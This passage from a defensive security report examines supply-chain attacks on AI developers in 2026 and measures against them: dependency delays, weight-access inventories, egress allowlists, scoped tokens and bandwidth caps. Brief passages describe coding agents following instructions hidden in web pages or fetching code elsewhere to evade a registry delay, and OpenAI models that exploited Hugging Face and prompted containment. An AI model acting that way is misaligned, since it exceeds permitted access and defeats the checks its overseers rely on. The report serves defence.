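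A better approach is to exempt security fixes from the delay, as Dependabot does. Its three-day delay applies only to ordinary updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The exemption should depend on an advisory in an independent database, never on the release's own description, because an attacker can call any release an urgent security fix. If the flaw is in a part of the package that the company does not use, the fix can wait like any other update.

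Each exemption should also name one exact version. Some of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied exempted security-critical libraries, such as those for cryptography, altogether. The motive was sound, but anyone who takes over such a library can then reach those projects on the day they publish a malicious version. Santos-Grueiro describes the same mistake with pnpm's origin rule, which blocks the legitimate Axios 0.30.3 as well as the attackers' 0.30.4, because the maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand. A team that responded by exempting every version of Axios would also have admitted 0.30.4.

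An engineer should read the changes in an urgent fix before approving it, which is feasible because most such fixes are short. This should happen within hours for a machine that faces the internet, but a build server that nobody outside the organization can reach can usually wait until the next day.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install the new version right away and get hacked, which warns everyone else. If all users waited a week, the argument goes, they would all get hacked a week later.

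The March attack on LiteLLM gives the objection some support. According to Integrity360, researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the malware because a mistake in it crashed their system. They were unlucky early users, and the attackers would presumably have fixed the mistake in their next version.

Most quick attacks can be exposed without a victim, however, because security firms scan new packages as soon as they appear. StepSecurity's scanner caught the TanStack packages. *One Detector Fits All (2025)* describes another scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with only two false alarms a day for a person to review. Scanners like these work the same whether or not users wait to install a package, and waiting gives the scanners time to finish.

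The objection is stronger for hidden backdoors. No scanner reported the one in xz utils, and Freund came across it only because he was running a test edition of Debian. If everyone had waited 30 days, he would probably have found it about 30 days later. Someone has to run new versions early, and it should be people who choose to, on machines where an infection would do little harm.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes moving the delay into the registry. The registry would notify a project's maintainers of each new version and hold it for a few days, so that scanners and volunteer testers could examine it before ordinary users could install it. Debian already holds new packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. A delay in the registry would protect even people who have never heard of release-age delays. The notification alone might have exposed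 the Axios attack, though the attackers controlled Saayman's computer and might have hidden the message from him. The registry would need staff to let urgent fixes through, and the essay suggests charging companies for faster reviews.

An AI developer can do some of the work of a registry queue during its own waiting period, though it can't make npm or PyPI adopt one. It can test each new version of the packages that run near its signing keys or training machines, much as it would test a vendor's update, but on a disposable machine that holds fake credentials. If a package reads the fake credentials and sends them out, the developer catches it several days before it could reach a real machine and can warn the registry and everyone else.

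## Listing the outside code that can reach an AI developer's model weights

Testing new versions with fake credentials and rebuilding packages from source take engineers' time, so an AI developer can do them for only a few dozen components. To choose them, it needs to know which outside code could give an attacker access to its model weights. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a poor starting point because it does not show which machines run a program or what those machines can access.

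It is easier to start from the weights and work outwards:

1. List every machine and account that can read the weights, including training machines, the servers that answer users, test machines and backups.
2. List the outside code that runs on them.
3. List everything that can change those machines or log in to them, such as the build pipeline and the administrators' laptops.
4. List the outside code that runs there, then repeat the third step for those machines too.

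The work can stop at a machine that holds no useful credentials and whose output no machine closer to the weights will run. For a typical AI developer, the result might look like this:

| Outside code | Where it usually runs | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training frameworks | Training machines | Direct |
| Chip drivers and libraries | Training machines and model servers | Direct |
| Container images | Training machines and model servers | Direct, for anything in the image that runs |
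| Inference servers | Machines that answer users | Direct, because they load the weights |
| Downloaded model files | Research and test machines | Direct if loading the file runs code and the machine can also open the developer's own models |
| Gateways to model providers | A shared server | Usually a path, through the keys the server holds |
| Build pipelines and scanners | Build machines | A path, through the programs they produce |
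| Editors and their extensions | Employees' laptops | A path, through the employee's logins |
| Coding agents | Laptops, cloud machines, sometimes training machines | A path or direct, depending on where the agent works |

### Code that runs beside the weights

Training frameworks handle the weights at every step of training. In December 2022, an attacker got malware into the nightly builds (daily test versions) of PyTorch, one of the most widely used frameworks. PyTorch kept one of the packages it needed, torchtriton, in its own package index. In an attack known as dependency confusion, the attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to the public index PyPI, and the standard Python installer chose that one. People who used this installer to install the nightly build on Linux from 25 to 30 December received the attacker's package.

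According to the PyTorch team's notice, the malware collected login keys and other files from the user's home folder and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. It took only files smaller than about 100 kilobytes, which is large enough for a key but not for a model. The stable edition was unaffected. The team renamed the package and registered the new name on PyPI to stop anyone else from claiming it. An AI developer should likewise register the names of its private packages, or set its internal registry never to look up those names in public registries. It should also keep nightly builds off any machine that can read valuable weights.

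Chip drivers are even closer to the weights, because part of a driver runs with the full privileges of the operating system's kernel. Most AI developers depend on Nvidia for the driver and several libraries. Nvidia publishes the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver, but not for the rest of the driver or for libraries such as CUDA. There are few such components and they change only occasionally, so a developer can test each new version for weeks on a machine without valuable weights.

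A container image may hold hundreds of packages that somebody else chose, so an inventory entry reading only "PyTorch image" is of little use. The developer has to list the image's contents and should identify the image by its hash, because the owner can move a label such as "latest" to a different image as easily as an action's tag can be moved.

An inference server loads a model and uses it to answer requests. An open-source server such as vLLM holds the weights in memory, depends on many other packages and often takes requests from strangers. A developer that writes its own server still has to list the outside packages that the server uses.

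Downloaded model files are easy to overlook as outside code because people think of them as data. AI developers often download other companies' open models to compare with their own. Many older files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when loaded, and Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded only the numbers and a few harmless kinds of data from these files. Researchers can still turn this restriction off when an old file fails to load, and many older copies of PyTorch remain in use.

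The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only numbers and their descriptions. But some models come with Python code that the loading program will run if the researcher allows it, whatever format the weights are in. A developer can accept only safetensors files, and have an engineer read any accompanying code and copy it into the company's own repository. Each download should name an exact version, because a model's publisher can change its files later.

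### A security scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline, March 2026

Components further from the weights are harder to trace, as the two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 illustrate. Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, a shared server that holds their keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026).

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers exploited a badly configured pipeline in late February and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect older version labels to their own code.

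The malicious code stole credentials first and then let the real scan run, so a pipeline that used it appeared to work normally. Aqua removed the code in about three hours. Three days later the attackers published two more malicious images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

LiteLLM's pipeline used the Trivy scanner to check its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons why this led to a compromise. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI and to container registries. On 24 March the attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions straight to PyPI, where they stayed for about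 40 minutes.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image used pinned packages. Other people could have received the malware without choosing LiteLLM. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and other AI tools could install the package as a transitive dependency. A developer that listed only the packages its engineers had asked for would have missed these indirect installations.

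SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports estimates from the security firm CloudSEK of 2,500 affected organizations and more than 430,000 affected build pipelines. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification, so they are better read as an estimate of how far the malware could have spread than as a count of break-ins. CloudSEK also lists well-known companies as potentially affected, including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, but this doesn't establish that they were broken into.

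Aqua's paid product also contains Trivy, but Aqua found no sign that the attack affected it. Aqua builds that product in a separate system and adds new open-source versions of Trivy only after a security review, which delays them. LiteLLM did not have this separation or delay.

A security scanner belongs on the inventory even if it reduces other risks, because it has to read a company's code and engineers tend to trust it and give it broad access. A compromised scanner in an AI developer's pipeline could steal the credentials used to publish the program that later loads the weights.

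### A key that nobody revoked, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its pipeline, pinned its tools and began signing its container images, but in October the pipeline still built and signed a malicious release.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

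The attacker used it on 10 October. The platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes, and somebody had given it one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The token gave the attacker full control of every repository in the organization. It came from a session that had already passed two-factor login, so GitHub did not require a second factor before sensitive changes.

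The attacker then added temporary workflows to internal repositories, collected the tokens of two more engineers, and deleted the records within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Eleven days later, on 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a repository whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by a hyphen. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.

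LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Two-person approval works only if an attacker cannot obtain both people's credentials from one place. Jensen and Wang say the owner's token could also have removed the stricter rule. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

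| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The malicious version 1.107.0 reaches PyPI |
| 11:46 | The matching container images appear |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

The images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them, and until then the "latest" tag pointed to a malicious image. Running the official container had protected customers in March, but in October the malicious container images were available for longer than the malicious package, so a developer can't permanently mark one way of installing a component as the safe one.

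*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), traces the theft to Python startup hooks, which are instructions that Python runs whenever it starts. The malware could therefore run alongside a program that never used LiteLLM. One of the March versions also included a startup file. So the inventory has to list everything installed on a machine, including software that the program handling the weights doesn't use.

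*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, which found that the malware took login keys, saved browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and, from the gateway's database, the model providers' keys. On a cloud machine, it also requested the credentials of the machine's role, which determines what the machine may open. If that role can read the storage where the weights are, the gateway has direct access to them, even though people don't usually think of a gateway as handling weights. The company should check what each machine's role can open before filling in the last column of the inventory.

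Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of affected organizations was probably much smaller, since one company's pipelines can download a package many times. Martin reported that five days after the attack, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals do this to run AI services at the victim's expense. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker had also mainly searched for keys to AI providers. This suggests the attacker was interested in using models, but it is little evidence either way about stealing weights. However, a cloud credential that opens one service may open others, and a thief can sell it to someone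 with different aims.

The October attacker remains unidentified. LiteLLM responded by cancelling every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. In both attacks, a team had known for weeks or months that credentials were exposed but had replaced only some of them. An AI developer can avoid this by keeping a list of where each credential works and closing an incident only after someone has tried every old credential and confirmed that it no longer works.

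### Coding agents that install packages themselves

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision. LiteLLM's agents only needed to propose changes to some repositories, but the token they used could control all of them. The inventory should therefore record each agent as a user, with its own account and a list of its permissions. An agent that uses an employee's login can reach everything the employee can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted.

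Agents also install outside code. At the rate Bloom estimates, an inventory that someone updates by hand each quarter would be badly out of date within days. A program has to compile the inventory from the machines, ideally every day, and record which agent installed each package and for what task. No person chose these packages, so there may be nobody who remembers them.

An agent might install the wrong package for reasons that rarely apply to people. It can make up a plausible package name, which an attacker may have registered in advance. It can also follow instructions hidden in a web page or a project's documentation. If the internal registry holds back a new version, an agent trying to finish its task might fetch the code from somewhere else. The delay therefore protects the developer only if the agent has no other way to download software.

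Where the agent works matters most. On a programmer's laptop, it is a possible route to the weights, much as the editor extension was a route to GitHub's internal code. But AI developers also want agents to run experiments, which may mean working on training machines. Any package the agent installs there runs alongside the weights within seconds. On those machines, the developer can limit the agent to a fixed set of packages prepared in advance. This will slow some research, and teams will ask for exceptions when the set is too small, so someone has to be available to add packages quickly.

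### What attackers took from Mistral

Mistral's exposure in May 2026 came from the TanStack worm. The company reported no impact on its infrastructure and closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the attack began, but the attackers described the incident very differently. The malicious npm versions of Mistral's packages could not run because they referred to a missing file, but the malicious Python version worked.

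*TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* (Apostol, 2026) reports the attackers' unverified claim to have about 450 internal repositories, some 5 gigabytes, covering training, fine-tuning, model delivery, experiments and future projects. They asked for $25,000 and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. Mistral confirmed to reporters that attackers had broken into its code management system, but its advisory does not mention the intrusion. According to TechRadar, the company denied that the attackers had reached its core code, hosted services, user data or research environments.

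The two accounts overlap, because a code management system can hold hundreds of repositories outside the core code, and many of them might concern training or experiments. The 5 gigabytes stolen also fits a theft of code better than one of weights, since the full weights of a large model would take up more space. That much data could still include a lot of information about how a company trains its models.

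The dispute resumed on 17 September, when someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that the company denied any intrusion. Amir (2026) reports in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May. Both could be true if the seller was offering an old copy of genuine code. In that case, the attackers did take source code in May, though this doesn't show whether any of it was important. A company in Mistral's position can cancel any credentials in stolen code, but it can't make the ideas secret again, and copies may be on sale for years.

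Reports also disagree about how the attackers got in. Notebookcheck (2026) attributes the breaches at GitHub, OpenAI and Mistral to the poisoned Nx Console extension. The extension can't explain the malicious Mistral packages, which appeared on 11 and 12 May, because the attackers published it on 18 May. A developer that relied on the article might have checked its code editors and overlooked its JavaScript packages.

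The malicious Mistral package did not affect LiteLLM because LiteLLM had never used it. LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral over the internet with a general-purpose library, according to its incident reports. An AI developer that needs only a few functions from a provider's package can often do the same, which removes the package from its inventory.

### How much a shorter list helps

The chance that at least one component delivers malware grows with the length of the list. If, hypothetically, each component had an independent 0.1% chance of delivering malware in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* components did so would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

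| Components with a path to the weights | Yearly chance for each | Chance that at least one delivers malware |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | About 39% |
| 50 | 0.1% | About 5% |
| 500, with a delay that stops nine attacks in ten | 0.01% | About 5% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true rate, and it certainly differs between a chip driver and a volunteer's package. They also give the chance that malware arrives in at least one component on the list, which is much higher than the chance that someone steals the weights. Under these assumptions, cutting the list by nine tenths helps as much as a delay that stops nine attacks in ten. But removing a component also prevents it from delivering well-hidden backdoors that a delay would let through.

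The example assumes that components are compromised independently, which isn't true when one compromise leads to others. Such links can make a compromise less likely in a given year but much larger when it happens. Suppose the 500 components fall into ten groups of 50, and an attacker who corrupts one member of a group always corrupts the rest. If each component's yearly chance of compromise is still 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromise in a year falls to about 1%, but each one corrupts 50 components at once.

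In practice the yearly chance would not stay at 0.1% either, because each theft of credentials gives attackers new ways to corrupt other software. Australian police, who charged two alleged members of TeamPCP after arresting them in August, say the group compromised more than 1,000 organizations and stole the credentials of more than half a million users, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). After a theft on that scale, a project may be much more likely to ship malware in June than it was in January, even if its own code and staff haven't changed.

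Independence matters most where one component is supposed to catch a fault in another. If a scanner and a package it checks each had an independent 0.1% chance of delivering malware in a given year, both would do so in the same year about once in a million years. If corrupting the scanner gave the attacker a one-in-ten chance of corrupting the package, both would do so at least once in 10,000 years, or at least a hundred times as often. The scanner Trivy and the package LiteLLM delivered malware within a week of each other.

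A developer can use the inventory to find such links before an attack by recording who publishes each component near the weights, which pipeline builds it and which outside tools that pipeline runs. Many open-source projects publish their pipeline instructions, so a program can collect much of this. If a tool is found to be corrupted, the developer can stop taking updates from every project whose pipeline uses it until that project has replaced its credentials. Aqua found the malicious Trivy release on 19 March, and the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on 24 March, so a developer with this inventory would have had about four days to act.

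## Limiting what a poisoned component can do once it runs

Some attacks come without warning, so even a developer that acts on every warning will eventually run malware from a supplier. The harm then depends on what the infected machine can connect to and which credentials it holds, both of which the developer can restrict beforehand.

### Refusing outbound connections by default

SUNBURST, the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion, was of little use to the attackers until it contacted them. In 2021 Senator Ron Wyden asked why federal agencies had not used firewalls to block that contact. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers did not need to connect to unknown machines on the internet. CISA (2021) agreed in its reply that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware".

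CISA had also seen victims whose firewalls blocked SUNBURST's connection attempts and who suffered nothing further. This is weak evidence that the firewalls protected them, because the attackers followed up on fewer than 1% of recipients, so most victims without such a firewall suffered nothing further either. The backdoor's design is better evidence. As Maccaglia explains in *Sunburst Analysis*, it downloaded the second-stage malware over a web session to its command server, so an infected server that could not open that session could not have received the malware.

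CISA wrote in its letter that blocking does not work against every type of intrusion and that some agencies may need the connections for their work. Security experts told SC Magazine that blocking alone would not have kept the attackers out. They were probably right about the campaign as a whole, since the same attackers also used cloud partners' accounts and stolen certificates.

The US National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST both advise blocking all traffic except what an organization needs. CISA agreed but thought it impractical to order every agency to adopt particular settings. An AI developer has only its own network to configure, and it can start with build servers, training machines and vendors' monitoring products. These need few outside addresses, or none if an internal registry supplies their packages.

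The firewall needs a list of permitted addresses, because a list of known bad ones is always out of date. The TanStack malware sent stolen credentials through the Session messenger's file service, and TanStack says blocking those addresses was the only possible network defence. Few companies would have already blocked a messaging app, but a build server limited to permitted addresses would have blocked the connection.

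A list of permitted destinations can still be too broad. The 3CX malware and the poisoned Nx extension both fetched their instructions from GitHub, so a firewall that allowed all of GitHub would have let both through. A developer can put a filter between its servers and GitHub that allows only its own repositories. The developer should also limit each protected server's DNS lookups to the names on its list, because the fake PyTorch package sent out stolen files disguised as lookups.

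The main drawback is the labour. Someone has to log each product's connections for a few weeks to learn what it needs, then update the list of allowed addresses when a vendor changes one. Laptops are harder to restrict because researchers need the open web. Watching for strange traffic is a poor substitute for blocking it. CISA knew of no agency or company whose anomaly detection would have caught the SolarWinds attack, and Maccaglia says analysts tend to accept odd traffic from a monitoring system as normal.

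### Install scripts and throwaway build machines

Switching off install scripts stops malware that runs during installation, but not malware that runs when a package is imported. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes an attack of each kind, both from 19 May 2026. In the first, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages with a payload that ran on installation, so switching off install scripts should have kept it inactive. In the second, they published three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package for Python, with a payload that ran on import, as it did in the malicious Mistral package.

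Blocking install scripts by default takes little effort, since the developer only has to keep a short list of the packages that need them. It also gives the developer time to remove a poisoned package that has been installed but not yet used, before it does any harm.

A throwaway build machine starts clean, runs one build and is then deleted, so malware cannot stay on it to infect the next build. But malware needs only seconds to steal credentials, and Hartman tells companies to treat even short-lived build machines as exposed if they imported durabletask. The durabletask malware could also spread inside a cloud account through the tools that administrators use to run commands on other machines, so a build machine's role should not include permission to use those tools.

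The developer gets more protection by splitting the build so that outside code never runs next to a credential or an open connection:

| Stage | Network access | Credentials | Does outside code run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Internal registry only | None | No |
| Build and test | None | None | Yes |
| Publish | Signing service and release site only | One token, valid for minutes | No |

The developer still has to compare independent builds. Many existing builds download files halfway through, and those builds will fail until an engineer lists the files in advance. Each stage should run in its own virtual machine, because containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel could let malware cross from one container to another. Virtual machines take longer to start, which engineers will notice on short builds.

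### Short-lived and narrow tokens

Grafana Labs, the monitoring company, replaced its credentials after the TanStack malware ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May 2026, but it missed one. According to the timeline the company published in June, the attacker made a first malicious change with a stolen bot account at 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the infection, and began copying the repositories about six hours later. If the missed credential had been valid for only an hour, it would have expired by then, even though nobody had cancelled it.

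Making a token expire quickly does not help against a fast attacker. In the Nx case, the attackers used the stolen token less than a minute after the infection began. Against an attack that fast, the limit has to come from the token's scope, meaning what it can do. Grafana's overlooked credential gave access to all of the company's repositories. By contrast, code stolen from the security company CrowdSec included one working cloud credential, but that credential could only send messages to a single notification channel. Someone tried the credential in August and got no further, according to The Hacker News.

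Grafana now uses a token broker, a service that issues each program a short-lived token for one task. The broker needs strong protection, because whoever controls it can issue tokens for everything. LiteLLM's October compromise began with the master key to a platform that held a similarly powerful token. Many tokens issued under older practices also need to be cancelled. Hartman reports that GitHub's clean-up in May cancelled about 61,274 npm tokens that could publish packages without a second login factor.

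### Revoking credentials after an infection

Grafana says the data it had on 11 May led it to believe it had replaced everything. It learned otherwise from the attacker, who demanded a ransom not to publish the code. The security team became aware of the demand on 16 May, almost two days after the copying began. Grafana refused to pay, citing the FBI's guidance. It found that the attacker had also taken business contacts' names and email addresses, but had not reached customers' production systems.

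Grafana then cancelled or replaced every credential the attacker could have reached, whether or not there was evidence of theft, and finished about 30 hours after confirming the breach. Doing the same on 11 May would have broken some automated jobs for a day or two. Instead, the company froze all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May, one repository at a time. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and reviewed 2,300 past changes in one critical repository.

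Responders should work from a list of everything the infected machine could open, because logs of what the malware took are often incomplete. A developer that has recorded each machine's access in its inventory can produce that list within minutes.

CrowdSec didn't know that it had a stolen GitHub token to revoke. An employee had just left, and the company had kept his GitHub access open so that he could finish some work. On 22 May an attacker used a token from his account to copy CrowdSec's private repositories. CrowdSec removed the account three days later for unrelated reasons and learned of the theft only when the code appeared on a forum on 16 September, 117 days after the copying. By then the token no longer existed, and the logs CrowdSec could check had no record of it. GitHub's support staff traced the token and confirmed the link to TanStack.

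The company had already removed his other access, and it says this is why its cloud systems showed no suspicious activity. A departing employee with work to finish can have a new account that can access only one repository and expires on a fixed date.

CrowdSec's first public statement was also wrong. On 17 September CrowdSec (2026) said that no client data or names had leaked, but a day later it reported that the repositories contained the email addresses of 83 users and the details of 51 potential investors. Files like these build up in source code repositories over the years, so a company should search the stolen repositories before it says what they contained.

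The order of the clean-up also matters. According to Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malware carried a dead man's switch. Borecraft (2026), a small site that publishes security bulletins, explains that a background program kept testing the stolen GitHub token and deleted the user's home folder once GitHub rejected it, and advises disabling that program before revoking any token. The malware also wrote itself into the settings of VS Code and Claude Code, where it survived the removal of the package.

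A security team can handle this by disconnecting the machine from the network, copying its disk, and then cancelling the tokens from another computer. The disconnected machine should never receive GitHub's refusal. If nobody can reach the laptop within an hour or so, cancelling the tokens anyway is better, because the repositories they open matter more than one home folder.

### Signing keys kept in hardware

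OpenAI replaced its signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026 because malware had run where it might have copied them. A hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing its key, removes that risk. Malware on a connected machine can still send the device files to sign, but only while it has access, and the device can log every request. The team can then compare the log with its list of planned releases instead of replacing the certificate and making every user update.

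The device would not have helped SolarWinds or 3CX, whose own release processes submitted the corrupted files for signing. It costs money, adds a step to each release and needs a backup, since a company that loses its only key cannot sign updates. For a developer with apps on many people's computers, these are small burdens compared with one emergency replacement.

### Keeping the weights where laptops cannot go

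Model weights are harder to isolate than a signing key because researchers need them to train models and customers need them online to use the models, as OpenAI explained in 2024 in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The weights must also be decrypted before use, so encryption protects them on a stolen disk but not from malware inside the program that loaded them.

A developer can block employees' machines from connecting to the environment that holds the model weights. Researchers submit jobs to a queue, and the environment runs them and returns measurements and logs. Malware on a researcher's laptop then can't steal a login that gives access to the weights. It could still tamper with a job, so a second person should review any new code before it runs in the environment, and the environment should limit the size of the results it returns. This will slow researchers down,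 especially when a job fails and they can't examine the machine.

Some employees will occasionally need direct access to the weights. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in a May 2025 report that such an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and that the permission expires automatically. This should stop malware that has taken over one employee's account, but not a poisoned training framework, which reads the weights as part of its normal operation.

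### The arithmetic of a bandwidth limit

Malware that can already read a model's weights still has to get them out. Weights are very large, so a cap on outgoing traffic slows a thief far more than it slows most legitimate work. At 10 gigabits a second, sending one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes 800 seconds.

| Data | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
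|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days 6 hours |
| Source code, 5 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| A token, 100 bytes | Instant | Instant | Instant |

TeamPCP claimed to have taken 5 gigabytes from Mistral. A bandwidth cap strict enough to delay the theft of model weights by nine days would have delayed that theft by about an hour, and a token is too small for any cap to delay its theft noticeably. Bandwidth limits protect weights and little else, so the developer still needs the permitted list and narrowly scoped tokens.

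The cap must apply to the whole environment. If each of 20 machines may send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls them all can move the terabyte in about 11 hours. A thief may also shrink the file first by storing each number less precisely, which makes the copy of the model somewhat worse. At a quarter of the size, the transfer takes a little over two days instead of nine.

The cap only gives people more time to notice a theft. Customers ran the corrupted Orion for about nine months before anyone found the backdoor. In that time, a thief could copy out a terabyte of weights at about a third of a megabit a second, which is hard to notice on a busy network. The developer should therefore also count the total sent to each destination over weeks. An alarm that brings a response within an hour helps much more, because at 10 megabits a second a thief could take only 4.5 gigabytes in that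 hour, less than half a percent of the weights.

A developer can serve customers under a low cap on outbound bandwidth. Ten megabits a second could carry roughly 200,000 words of plain text every second, before allowing for encryption and formatting. Images and video need far more, so a developer that offers them has to keep the machines that send them apart from the machines that hold the model weights. Moving weights to a new data centre also requires an exception to the cap, which gives an attacker an opening while it lasts.

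### What AI developers say they have in place

Anthropic put some of these measures in place in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. In its announcement, it called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" and said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It published no figure for the limits. One early benefit of the controls was that the company had to find out how data left its systems. Its longer report adds that it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

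The report also lists a build pipeline that verifies signatures, and software that lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. Anthropic says this restriction, together with its monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malware. The restriction would probably not stop a malicious package, because the package runs inside a programming tool the company has already approved.

The standard was meant to resist criminals, including organized groups, and untargeted attacks by states. It excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company, for example with new attack chains. It would cover TeamPCP but probably not the SolarWinds attackers, so Anthropic's 2025 account is not evidence that the company could have withstood an operation like SolarWinds.

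OpenAI's public statements became more specific over the following year. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI named access controls, limits on outgoing traffic and monitoring as the base of its defences. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) added isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection and encryption for weights.

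The most relevant commitment came eleven days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The company was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing permanent privileges. Its main concern was not poisoned packages but its own models, some of which had exploited Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The same barriers should also contain malware, since network restrictions apply to a connection whether an AI model or a malicious package opens it.

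OpenAI's experience is also the best available evidence of the expense and delay involved. The company wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, many workloads for Astra, its newest model at the time, were still paused until engineers could move them to the new environments. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that on 23 October the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and had barred internet access for training its frontier models. Some of the delay was for tests of the models' behaviour, so the security work alone took less time than those dates suggest. A developer that builds the isolation before it has hundreds of workloads to move will spend less and lose less time.

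These are the companies' own descriptions, and a company can have a control in place while exempting many systems from it. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2025 when it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps. Someone judging a developer's defences should ask for the current list of exemptions, the total rate at which data can leave the weights environment when all of them are in use, and how long the on-call team took to respond to its last test alarm.

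## Weighing this route against other ways into a hardened organization

An AI developer that adopted every safeguard against poisoned software might have little money left for the other ways attackers get in, such as unpatched servers, calls to the help desk and bribed employees. The case for treating suppliers as a special danger goes like this:

1. Hardened organizations run suppliers' code with high privileges.
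2. Suppliers are, on average, easier to break into than the organizations they serve.
3. An attacker can find a supplier that serves the chosen target.
4. Code running inside the target leads to the asset it guards most closely.
5. Attacking a supplier is therefore a cheap way in.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and a developer can make some of them untrue of itself.

### How much privilege suppliers' code has

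CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert about the SolarWinds attackers, says Orion typically uses many highly privileged accounts because administrators gave it wide access to monitor the whole network. Several of those administrators worked for federal agencies and security firms, so this applies to hardened organizations too. AI developers are in a similar position because they run popular machine-learning platforms beside the weights. RAND expects these platforms would fail a strict security review because they have so many dependencies.

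The customer decides how much privilege to grant, however. CISA let agencies that had the backdoor but no sign of further intrusion resume using Orion after a rebuild, provided they cut its connections to the internet, removed its cloud accounts and limited its remaining accounts to the privileges those accounts needed. CISA evidently thought Orion could do its job with much less access than customers had given it.

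### Whether suppliers are easier to break into

Nobody has measured how well suppliers are defended compared with their customers. The public record can't settle this, because it includes the suppliers that attackers breached but not those that kept them out. Some suppliers, such as Microsoft and GitHub, are hardened organizations themselves.

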